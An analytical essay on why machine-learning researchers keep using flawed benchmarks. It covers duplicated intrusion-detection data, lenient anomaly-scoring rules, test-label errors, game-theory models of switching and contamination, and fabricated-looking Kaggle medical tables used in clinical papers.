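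Even in the improved version that Zaro started from, 384,774 of about 2.1 million usable flows (18%) were either exact duplicates or had the same measurements as a flow with a different label. Removing duplicates tends to lower a score because it reduces the overlap between training and test data, but removing contradictory flows tends to raise it, since no detector can classify two identical records correctly if their labels differ.

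Zaro cites a study by Lanvin and colleagues as showing that the original errors substantially changed measured detection, but the new experiments use only corrected data, so they can't confirm the size or direction of the change. They do show that a corrected dataset can still produce excellent scores. With a random split, all four models had an F1 of about 0.986 and detected at least 99.9% of the attacks. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the original errors could have inflated these F1 scores by at most about 0.014.

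The excellent scores are weak evidence of how well the models detect new attacks. A random split puts flows from the same attack in both the training and test data, so Zaro calls the results ceilings. Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic lowered detection only a little, to between 96.2% and 99.8% for the three models included. But when an entire attack family was missing from the training data, average detection of that family was 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for another tree-based model, and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks. A team that adopts the corrected data but keeps the random split could therefore still report near-perfect detection.

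### A scoring rule that rewards guessing

Even with sound data, a team can get an inflated score by counting hits too generously. This happened in time-series anomaly detection, where a program monitors readings from a machine, a spacecraft or a web service and flags unusual periods. For years the standard rule was point adjustment, which gave a detector credit for a whole anomaly if it flagged any reading within it. The rule has some appeal because a single alarm may be enough to alert an operator.

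Suppose a series has 10,000 readings, including one fault that lasts for 500. A detector flags 100 readings at random, and about 5 of them fall within the fault. Without adjustment, it has 5 true positives, 95 false positives and 495 false negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.02. With adjustment, a single flag within the fault makes all 500 of its readings count as detected. That leaves no false negatives and the same 95 false positives, so F1 rises to 0.91. At least one of 100 random flags will fall within the fault over 99% of the time.

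*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the state of the art under this rule. Lyu got an F1 of 0.891 from random scores on artificial data. Researchers have since proposed several replacements, but most of the evidence that these do not reward guessing came from their inventors. Lyu, who invented none of them, tested them on 250 series from a public archive and on five other benchmarks.

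The test compared detectors that had no information about the anomalies with the best of six real detectors. Lyu counted a measure as inflated on a series if an uninformed detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score. The table shows the share of the 250 series on which this happened, by the number of random attempts the experimenter could choose from.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
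|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Point adjustment only if the detector flags at least half of the anomaly | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Every replacement works reasonably well with a single attempt, but AUC becomes unreliable when someone runs many attempts and reports the best. Each of these series has only one anomaly, so a random detector's AUC varies widely around 0.5, and a lucky attempt can score close to 1. Luck affects precision much less. Only 0.34% of the readings in a typical series are anomalous, so most random alarms are false in any attempt.

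Affiliation F1 is so lenient that a random detector typically scores 0.68 in a single attempt. With 41 attempts, the metric did worse than point adjustment, which it was meant to replace and under which random detectors passed the same criterion on about 76% of the series. The results also depend on the benchmark. Scores were barely inflated on one benchmark where the real detectors were strong, but on another, random detectors passed on a quarter of the series even under a measure based on precision and recall. Picking the best of 41 random detectors is an extreme case, but Roth's experiment with random seeds showed that ordinary models also gain from this kind of selection.

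The stricter rules also affected how methods ranked. Park and Kang (2026), in *PaAno*, cite two studies in which large neural networks had no significant advantage over simpler methods under rigorous evaluation. They then tested their own small network without point adjustment on TSB-AD, a benchmark with corrected labels. It had the best results of the methods they compared, so the cleaner evaluation let them show what a small network could do.

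### Corrections that raise scores

Wrong test labels can push a score in either direction. Let e be the share of test cases with a wrong label. Among these cases, let r be the share on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the label, and c the share on which it gives the right answer. The flawed test gives the model credit for r and the corrected test gives it credit for c, so

inflation = e × (r − c)

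Suppose 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong. On those cases, a good model gives the right answer 90% of the time and repeats the wrong label 5% of the time, so its score rises by 4.25 points when someone corrects the labels. Another model has learned the labellers' habits. It gives the right answer on 15% of those cases and repeats the wrong label on 80%, so its score falls by 3.25 points. The correction could put the first model ahead even if it had been a few points behind.

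*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that an average of 3.3% of the labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. The figure for ImageNet's validation set is 6%, or 2,916 labels. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers confirmed that 54% of them were wrong. In the study's best-known example, a small network would overtake a larger one of the same type on corrected ImageNet labels if the originally mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent. People sometimes cite the study for the claim that label errors change how models rank, although this example depends on that increase.

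Correcting benchmarks has often raised language models' scores. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks, correcting wrong answers and removing questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as one that mentions ten cattle stalls and then twenty. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 on 300 questions to 4.3 on the 273 that remained. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 10.1 on 300 questions to 5.2 on 274.

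Their method favours corrections that raise scores. They inspected a question only if at least one model's answer disagreed with the key. If every model gave the same wrong answer as the key, the question stayed in the dataset. The method therefore finds mistakes that lowered models' scores but can miss mistakes that raised them.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a Stanford University study, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used models' results to look for faulty questions. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that do well overall should do better on each question. The researchers flagged questions that broke this pattern and gave the 50 most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks to reviewers. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

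Some of the faults were in the automatic marking. One GSM8K question asks for the total price of some ice creams, and the marking program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". The researchers found faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, nearly all of them in the marking. Other faults helped weaker models. To test whether a model would write a harmful stereotype, the safety benchmark AIR-Bench asked for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher.

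DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had the most striking change of rank. Truong and colleagues, citing the GSM8K revision by Vendrow and colleagues, report that the revision moved it from third-last to second among the models compared. The change is real but less dramatic than it sounds, because the models' scores were very close. On the 274 cleaned questions, DeepSeek-R1 made one error and 11 of the 24 models made three or fewer, so one or two faulty questions could move a model past many others.

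Fixing a dataset can lower or raise a team's score, depending on the flaw. Shortcuts, duplicates and lenient scoring rules inflate scores, so removing them usually lowers a model's score. Wrong answer keys and faulty marking mostly penalise good models, and correcting them usually raises the score. A team with a strong model would therefore have good reason to want these errors corrected. A team with a weak model might resist even though its own score would rise, because its rivals' scores would rise more.

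This difference can be used to test whether scores drive the choice of data. If they do, teams should adopt corrections that raise their results faster than corrections that lower them. If the main obstacle is ignorance or effort, a correction's effect on results should matter less. A small piece of evidence points to effort. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from the university's AI institute, reports that one of the Stanford researchers called the reaction to their work "mixed". Most people agreed that benchmarks should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. The researchers were working with benchmark developers, who have no model score to protect, so the effort of maintaining a benchmark is the likelier reason.

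## Why the first team to switch looks worse

The first team to switch to a corrected test can look worse than its rivals because their published scores come from the flawed version. Removing the flaw should lower the score of every method that benefited from it, so the team's ranking need not fall if its rivals are retested too. Suppose the best published accuracy on a benchmark is a rival's 93%, and a team has a new method that would get 94%. On a clean version of the test, the new method gets 81% and the rival's would get 78%. The new method is better on both tests, and its lead is larger on the clean one, but nobody has run the rival's method on the clean test. The team can print its 81% next to the rival's 93% and explain why the numbers are not comparable, or it can run the rival's method itself.

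### Rerunning a rival's method

The second option starts with finding the rival's code and data. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) covers 56 papers, of which 36 describe how the researchers prepared their data and only 24 share the prepared data. *AgentExpt* (2025), which introduces a system for recommending baselines and datasets, uses a catalogue of 108,825 AI papers whose links to code are only 13% complete. Some of that gap may come from the automatic cataloguing, but a team can't count on finding working code.

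If a method's code isn't available, the team has to write its own version, which may perform differently. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on faulty evaluation, gives the example of TRPO, a method for training programs by trial and error. On the same simulated task, one implementation earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 and another earned 500. Scoring can also differ. Scores on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, can change by 1.8 points depending on choices such as whether to lowercase the text, while the top two systems on one benchmark were 0.14 points apart.

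Researchers also often tune the settings of their own methods more carefully than those of the baselines. Liao and colleagues describe several areas where most of the reported progress disappeared once every method got the same tuning budget and the same underlying network. Readers therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a team reruns a rival's method and gets a lower score. The team can respond by running the method on both tests. If the team reproduces the published 93% on the old test and then gets 78% on the clean one, poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, but running both tests takes still more work.

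The computing time may be trivial for a small image classifier but prohibitive for a language model. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of English-French models from the French institute Inria that took 15 months and computing grants of more than a million processor-hours. No competitor will retrain such models on cleaned data just for one table.

Even a team that does all this can't change how other papers report their scores. Someone who collects scores from several abstracts will still find 81% in one and 93% in another, and reviewers may ask the team to compare its score with the higher figure.

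### A model with a tipping point

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these disadvantages can keep a whole field on the old test. Let s be the share of the field that uses the clean test. A team that stays on the old test has a 0.50 − 0.20s chance of getting its paper accepted. This chance falls as s rises because more reviewers know about the flaw. On the clean test the chance is 0.20 + 0.40s, which rises with s because there are more scores to compare with. The extra work is as bad for the team as a 0.06 drop in that chance, so its payoff is 0.14 + 0.40s.

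| Share on the clean test (s) | Payoff on the old test | Payoff on the clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

A team does better by switching when 0.14 + 0.40s > 0.50 − 0.20s, which simplifies to s > 0.6. In a field of 20 equally productive teams, 13 would have to be using the clean test first.

"All stay" is stable because a team that switches alone drops from 0.50 to 0.14. "All switch" is also stable because a team that goes back alone drops from 0.54 to 0.30. With these numbers, every team would be slightly better off if all switched, but no team gains by switching first. If exactly 60% of teams have switched, the field could go either way, and a small shift in either direction would make further shifts that way worthwhile.

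The threshold depends on how much extra work switching takes and how reviewers receive the clean test. If someone else reran all the baselines and published the scores, there would be no extra work and the threshold would fall to 0.5. If reviewers were more open to the clean test from the start, so that a lone switcher's chance was 0.40 instead of 0.20, the threshold would fall to about 0.27.

The model leaves out the compromise of reporting both scores. If reviewers judged such a paper by whichever test they preferred, a lone team would get 0.50 less 0.06 for the work, or 0.44. That is far better than 0.14, and it would give later teams something to compare with. But 0.44 is still less than 0.50, and it assumes that reviewers don't hold the drop from 94% to 81% against the team that disclosed it.

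### When staying pays whatever others do

The model describes a coordination problem, in which the best choice depends on what most others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by cheating, no matter what the others do, even though everyone would be better off if nobody cheated.

Changing one sign turns the first problem into the second. Suppose the payoff on the old test rises as rivals switch, so that it equals 0.50 + 0.20s. This could happen if readers can't tell which scores are inflated, because a high score then stands out more among lower, uninflated ones. If everyone else uses the clean test, a team gets 0.70 by staying on the old one and 0.54 by switching. If nobody else uses it, the team gets 0.50 by staying and 0.14 by switching. Each team therefore does better on the old test at every value of s, even though they would all be better off if everyone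 switched, with 0.54 each instead of 0.50.

A coordination problem needs only one large push, because teams then keep using the clean test without further pressure. In a prisoner's dilemma, they go back to the flawed test as soon as the pressure stops. Which problem a field faces depends largely on whether readers can see the flaw. A paper normally names its dataset and often its split, so a reader who knows about the flaw can discount the score. Leaked test questions in a language model's training data are much harder to see.

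### The contamination game

Godey and colleagues analyse that second situation in an appendix. The players are model developers, and each chooses a contamination level c between 0 and 1, the extent to which benchmark data enters the training data. A developer's payoff is

m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

where c̄ is the average level among the other developers. The terms are:

- m(c − c̄), the gain in benchmark scores relative to the others.
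- αc, the damage to the model's other abilities, which grows with contamination.
- βp(c), the penalty for being caught, β, times the probability of being caught, p(c). This probability is 0 at c = 0 and 1 at c = 1.
- γ, a fixed cost that applies only if c is above zero.

The value of c̄ does not affect a developer's choice of c, because the payoff subtracts the same amount, m × c̄, at every level of c. The developer weighs the net gain per unit of contamination, m − α, against the risk of being caught and the fixed cost, γ. If m − α is zero or negative, nobody contaminates. If it is positive, a developer raises c until the added risk equals the added gain, which happens where βp′(c) = m − α (p′ is the rate at which the probability of being caught rises). If the net gain at that level also covers γ, every developer chooses it.

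As an invented example, let m = 1, α = 0.2, β = 1, γ = 0.05 and p(c) = c². The rule gives 2c = 0.8, so c = 0.4. A developer who contaminates while the others stay clean gets 0.40 − 0.08 − 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11, compared with 0 for staying clean. If everyone contaminates, the relative gain disappears and each gets −0.29, but a developer who stayed clean alone would get −0.40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does 0.11 better by contaminating in either case, but all of them would be better off if nobody did it.

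The result depends on the assumption that other developers' behaviour changes only the relative score. If customers and reviewers punished contamination more harshly when most developers were clean, β would depend on c̄, the cancellation would fail, and the game could have two stable outcomes, as in the first model. The result also requires the risk of being caught to increase at a growing rate as c rises. Otherwise a developer would do best with either no contamination or as much as possible.

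The other key assumption is that m is greater than α. Godey and colleagues justify it by arguing that the field values a lead on well-known benchmarks more than the quality of a model's writing. They have some evidence that developers can trade writing quality for higher scores. When they continued training some of their models on a mixture that included benchmark test sets, the models reached competitive scores with a moderate loss in writing quality. However, the scores did not rise in proportion to the share of test data. Even when test sets made up 75% of the mixture, the models were only modestly ahead of comparable open ones, so the linear term m(c − c̄) overstates the reward for heavy contamination.

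Their account of their own decision is more direct evidence about incentives than the game is. While preparing the main models, they considered removing benchmark questions from the training data. They were unsure whether this was "in our best interest as a research team", because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed the questions or had not disclosed their data. They decided against it. This is only one team, but researchers rarely publish such reasoning.

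A benchmark's designers can try to reduce m. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the datasets in a combined ranking as voters and the models as candidates, then examines how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. The more datasets this requires, the less a developer gains by contaminating one of them.

### How concentrated fields are

If teams keep using the same datasets so that their results stay comparable, research on a task should cluster on a few datasets even when others exist. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked for this clustering in Papers With Code, a catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, with 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets.

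Koch and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for each task. It is the average difference in use between all pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, a task in which papers use one dataset 68 times and four others 8 times each has a Gini of 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The change was smaller in language tasks, and whether it was a rise or a fall depended on the statistical model.

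In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task. But researchers used these new datasets less than ones borrowed from other tasks, which made up at least 57.8% of dataset use in more than half of the tasks. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers reported tests on a dataset made for image generation. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

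These figures fit the tipping-point model but don't establish it. Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, because a community has to work with a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is good. They also note that few institutions can afford to collect large datasets or have access to medical records. A high Gini also doesn't show whether the popular dataset is flawed.

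Newer measurements are less direct because no central record tracks which benchmarks people use, according to *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026). In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) relied on citations and on stars, which programmers use to bookmark code they like. They assigned each language-model benchmark's citations and stars to the institutions behind it and found a Gini coefficient of about 0.89, with three institutions holding nearly half the total. Their robustness checks gave lower values, between 0.58 and 0.68, and they found no statistically significant trend over time.

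They also simulated how concentration arises. Each simulated evaluator either creates a new benchmark or picks an existing one, favouring popular benchmarks but avoiding those that others have overused. A stronger aversion to overused benchmarks made little difference, but adding even a few new ones broke up the concentration. However, creating a clean dataset does not by itself give anyone a reason to use it first, and data from Koch and colleagues suggest that this result is too optimistic. They found that concentration on individual tasks rose while researchers were creating plenty of new datasets.

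Fields also differ in how much they concentrate on a few datasets. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of education research, counts 286 uses of 172 datasets in 204 papers, an average of fewer than two uses per dataset. One prize-winning dataset appeared in only one paper.

Commercial developers also keep using old tests, but eventually drop them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists eleven model releases between April 2025 and March 2026, seven of which included a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 college-level questions. By August 2026, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers reported no MMLU scores for newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Several models had passed 90% by then, so a good score no longer set a model apart. In the model of switching,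 the payoff from staying with the old test had fallen for every developer at once. Developers may also have dropped MMLU for other reasons, such as cost or marketing.

### The case for staying

Keeping an old test is also scientifically defensible, because researchers need the same test over many years to see whether methods are improving. The textbook chapter *Datasets* warns that changing a benchmark can make new results impossible to compare with old ones. It also argues that most of a benchmark's scientific value lies in the relative performance of models. A flaw that inflates every method's score by ten points doesn't change their ranking.

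The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the best-known case for this view. He lists the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers build models that exploit quirks in the data, and writes that "all of this is true." But he maintains that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another far better than scores do, and he calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

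The evidence from image classification is strong. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. According to *Datasets*, all the models they tested did worse on the new tests, by about five years' worth of progress, but the models that did well on the old tests also tended to do well on the new ones. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and these ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

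Godey and colleagues found something similar in language models. HellaSwag is a test in which a model picks the right continuation of a text. Some of its items come from WikiHow, a website whose pages probably appear in much training data, and others come from video captions. The best of eight small models beat the weakest by 23.9 points on the WikiHow items and by 14.4 points on the caption items. Only two closely matched models swapped ranks.

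If rankings are this stable, however, the argument for staying is much weaker. A field that switched would keep its ranking and get more accurate scores. It could even keep the historical record. In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, accuracies on the old and new tests lay close to a straight line, so running a few well-known models on both tests would be enough to roughly convert the older scores. The remaining objection is that someone has to do the work of switching.

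### Where the order changes

Rankings hold when a flaw helps all methods about equally, but a leak or shortcut helps some more than others. As models A and B showed, overlap can put the worse model first. Retraining the vulnerability detectors on cleaner data also changed their order, although their final scores were close. The ImageNet experiments tested models on fresh images but did not remove a known leak. They show that rankings held when the data changed, which is weaker support for keeping a test that some methods can exploit.

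The ranking can also depend on the choice of task. In the 1990s, support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, did about as well as neural networks on handwritten digits. According to *Datasets*, this was one reason interest in neural networks faded, and researchers were slow to recognise that the networks were clearly better on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues more generally that the choice of tasks can favour some types of model and hold back others.

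In other cases the published comparison was unsound even on the old test. Liao and colleagues cite work on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, where a well-tuned older method beat all the newer ones. In document search, a method from 2004 beat every neural approach developed through 2019. These reversals came from better tuning, not cleaner data, but they show that published scores may never have been fairly comparable. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 517 papers on recommender systems and found that data splits with similar names can involve different experimental conditions. A team that stays on an old dataset to keep its scores comparable may therefore not achieve that.

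Hardt himself limits the claim for language models. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed data, so a worse model may score higher because its training included more material like the test. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. He also warns that when a ranking combines many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

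In applied work, even a correct ranking of models may not be enough. A clinic that wants to diagnose patients from voice recordings needs to know how accurate a model will be on new patients, and a ranking doesn't provide that.

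## What happens after a dataset's flaws are published

In the tipping-point model, a flawed test becomes less attractive as reviewers learn about the flaw, so publishing the flaw should start a move to a better test. Critics have published flaws in two medical tables on the data-sharing website Kaggle, in the usual way of splitting a heartbeat database, and in the network traffic of CIC-IDS2017. In each case, some researchers carried on as before, though probably for different reasons.

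### The Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking for medical data when he found two popular tables on Kaggle, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Neither came with any account of when, where, why or how the data were collected. In February 2026 he and his colleagues posted a critique, *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026), which the journal *BMC Medicine* published in June. They checked the tables against nine items on provenance (the record of where data came from) in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for medical prediction studies. According to a QUT news release (2026), the tables met none of the nine.

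The contents also looked wrong. The Retraction Watch news article *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* mentions thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, whereas real medical records usually have gaps. The February version of the critique, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), said the tables were likely "simulated or fabricated". The abstract of the journal version is more cautious and concludes that the researchers could not verify the data's authenticity.

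If a dataset has a leaky split, a team can separate the patients in the training and test sets, run its method again, and calculate how much the leak inflated its score. The patients in the stroke table may never have existed, so there is no clean version to run, and nobody knows whether a model with an AUC of 0.82 on that table would score 0.80 or 0.50 in a hospital.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 prediction studies that used one of the tables. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited another. Developers had built a further 11 into tools with a user interface, and two of those, both stroke risk calculators, were still online in mid-2026.

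The models had also appeared in 86 review articles. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, told Retraction Watch that this has a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. Some of the 125 papers gave their own accounts of where the stroke table came from. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, one to clinical volunteers and one to health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. These accounts contradict each other, and Barnett believes most of the authors were lying.

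Gibson and Barnett then raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The corresponding author of one paper replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data, and called it a "commonly accepted resource". The author treated other teams' use of the data as evidence that it was sound, which is a stronger claim than that using it makes results comparable. But those teams may have reasoned the same way, in which case nobody had checked the data. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April because its authors could not provide information about the data's origin or accuracy.

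By 10 July, according to QUT, journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles that used the tables, or about 6%. This small number is poor evidence that journals have decided to keep the rest, because less than five months had passed since the preprint and publishers give authors time to respond. In May, Elsevier and MDPI, which together had published 20 of the papers, told Retraction Watch that they would investigate or were already doing so.

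Kaggle left both tables up. A spokesperson called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" on the platform, where it is meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical decisions. That distinction is reasonable. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) describes a teaching tool for beginners that uses a modified stroke table with most of the same columns as the Kaggle one. A student can learn to clean a table whether or not the patients are real, but someone writing a medical paper can download the same file.

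Kaggle did remove another dataset that Barnett had criticised, a folder of faces supposedly showing stroke patients. It included film stars and people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that Barnett first told Kaggle the data was nonsense, but this didn't work. He then matched four of the photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal. The journal complained about copyright, and Kaggle took the folder down.

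The same article reports that the stroke table was still online in July and that researchers were still training models on it. In a preprint from early July, one team justified using the table by pointing out that more than 100 research articles had used it, a figure the team took from the critique. The preprint appears to be *Explainable AI for Stroke Prediction* (2026), posted on 9 July, which describes the dataset as widely adopted, with about 290,000 downloads and 103 research articles.

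*Explainable AI for Stroke Prediction* followed the advice on how to test a model, but it used a table that may not describe any real patients. The researchers split the data before any other processing to prevent leakage, and they did not pick a convenient split. They found that their preferred model, with an AUC of 0.812, did about as well as logistic regression at 0.819, and they did not claim to have beaten it. They then recommended further validation in clinics.

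A team that gives up the stroke table loses the whole study unless it can find other patients, rather than just lowering its scores as it would by giving up a leaky split. It therefore has a strong reason to keep the data even if the scores are mediocre.

### Twenty years of a clean split for heartbeats

A clean evaluation for heartbeat classification has existed since 2004, when De Chazal and colleagues published a subject-wise split of the MIT-BIH database. They showed that scores approached 100% when beats from the same patient appeared in both the training and test data. The split has 22 recordings for training and 22 for testing, and leaves out four recordings with paced beats. A team that already has the database can adopt the split by copying 44 record numbers into its program.

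*A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) checked 122 articles published from 2017 to 2024. Only 37 of them (30%) used different patients for training and testing, even though the review accepted any split by patient, not just the one from 2004.

The reviewers chose most of the 122 articles by citation count. They took the 70 most cited, added the ten most cited from each of the three latest years, and included 22 more about running models on small, low-power devices. The 30% therefore describes influential papers better than it describes the whole field. Influential papers may matter more, since newcomers are likely to copy their methods.

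Some of the other 85 articles had a defensible reason for using the same patient's data in both training and testing. Saadatnejad and colleagues, for example, designed a wearable monitor that learns from five minutes of its wearer's heartbeats. The review counts their article among those that did not follow the subject-wise protocol, but a monitor that adapts to one person should be tested on that person's later beats. Because of articles like this, 70% is too high as an estimate of the share with a flawed split, but Silva and colleagues do not report how many of the 85 there were.

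Of the 122 articles in the review, 68 followed the recommendations of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, on how to group heartbeats into classes, which measures to report and which databases to use. At least 31 of those 68 did not split their data by patient. Splitting by patient can lower scores drastically, as Li and colleagues found, while following the AAMI recommendations has no such obvious effect. The comparison is rough, but this is the pattern one would expect if scores influence which practices teams adopt.

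However, the AAMI standard doesn't specify how to divide the patients. A team could follow it exactly, shuffle the beats, and believe it had met every requirement. The gap between 68 and 37 could exist simply because one recommendation appears in a standard and the other in a research paper.

Other teams knew about both splits, because they reported results for both. Xing and colleagues had an accuracy of 98.3% when they used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, and 92.1% when they trained and tested on separate patients. Another neural network's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 88.3%, and its precision from 98.8% to 48.3%. The tipping-point model left out this compromise of reporting both scores. Both teams still got published, and their papers must have been well cited or had practical hardware results, because the reviewers selected papers on that basis. Two examples can't show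 whether the lower figures hurt their chances of publication.

The clean split has its own problems. According to the review, recordings 201 and 202 come from the same patient, yet one is in the training list and the other is in the test list. The split also leaves only 944 supraventricular ectopic beats for training, compared with about 2,200 if a team randomly puts 80% of all beats in the training set. Having fewer of these beats may explain part of the drop in recall. A team could fairly complain about these problems, but it could also make a better subject-wise split, which the reviewers would have accepted.

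### CIC-IDS2017 after its correction

Both the original CIC-IDS2017 and its corrected releases appear in papers from 2026. Zaro started from the improved release in November, while Jeet, Karn and Kumar (2026), in *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection*, used the original in June. They describe the dataset as a top standard for evaluating intrusion detection and do not mention the corrections in that description. Two papers are too few to establish how common use of the original still is.

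Jeet and colleagues combined a neural network that processes sequences with measurements of the data's geometric shape. They split the data at random and reported a perfect F1 score of 1.000. They grouped the flows into windows of 50 and started a new window every 25 flows, so each window shared half its flows with the next. If they made the windows before splitting the data, many test windows would have overlapped with windows in the training set.

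The neural network alone also scored 1.000 on this dataset, and so did a support vector machine, an old and simple classifier, so the test can't show whether the new part of the hybrid method is useful. The abstract mentions two weaker methods that the hybrid beat but not the support vector machine that tied with it.

The corrected data is free to download and still produces almost perfect results. Zaro got an F1 of about 0.986 on it with a random split, and most of the missing 0.014 comes from the detectors' alarm thresholds. Each threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of normal traffic, or about 400 of the 40,000 normal flows in the test. With some 14,600 attack flows, 400 false alarms lower F1 to 0.987 even if the detector finds every attack. Neither effort nor lower scores therefore seems a good explanation for staying with the original data. Habit, or not having heard of the corrections,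 seems more likely.

Zaro's paper also shows that researchers can publish an unwelcome result. Zaro originally planned to test detectors on artificial variants of known attacks, with a few truly unseen attack families as a quick check that the variants were realistic. When the detectors did well on the variants but badly on the unseen families, Zaro made the mismatch the paper's subject instead of dropping the check. A team can do this when the flaw itself is newsworthy, but a team that only wants to present a new detector can't do it every time.

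### What researchers knew about the flaws

The best evidence that teams use flawed datasets out of ignorance comes from computer security. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences for ten common flaws, including unrepresentative data, leakage, shortcuts and misleading measures. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had three or more of the flaws, at least in part. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers and leakage 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the flaws the reviewers found.

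They then sent a survey to 135 authors of these papers. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. All of them agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the flaws, and on average they admitted to 2.8. Most also agreed that researchers in the field were not sufficiently aware of the problems. Arp and colleagues concluded the same, but add that some authors may have deliberately not discussed them.

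The answers about individual flaws are more informative than the general conclusion:

- Testing only in a laboratory was the flaw that most respondents (92%) called frequent in security papers.
- For unsuitable performance measures, 69% called the flaw frequent and 62% called it easy to avoid.
- For ignoring how rare attacks are when interpreting the results, the figures were 77% and 46%.
- Unrepresentative data was frequent according to 69%, but respondents thought that it took more effort to avoid.
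- On leakage, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that it was easy to avoid.

Saving effort is a poor explanation for using unsuitable performance measures, since a team that has calculated accuracy can calculate precision from the same predictions in seconds. The remaining explanations are ignorance and a preference for measures that make the results look better. The survey can't separate these because its questions covered whether each flaw was common and avoidable, but not why authors had let it through. Even anonymously, it's easier to agree that one's field lacks awareness than to admit choosing a flattering measure. The 86 authors who didn't reply may also have been less willing to concede anything.

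Nearly all the respondents had read the critique by the time they answered, yet they agreed with its findings only 63% of the time on average. So a team that is told about a flaw may not accept it. Little, for example, disagreed with Saeb and colleagues over subject-wise splits, though both sides understood the problem equally well. A team that keeps a random split after reading a critique may just think the critics are wrong.

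Researchers outside security may also be unaware of a dataset's flaws. In April 2026 the journal *Heliyon* attached a warning to a 2023 paper that had used a collection of children's photographs to detect autism. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) reproduces the notice, which says someone had reported that the collection included people without an autism diagnosis. The paper's authors told the journal that they had not been aware of the concerns. They had an interest in saying so, but nobody has shown that it was false. Barnett, a medical statistician, told Retraction Watch that it had never occurred to him to ask whether a dataset was real.

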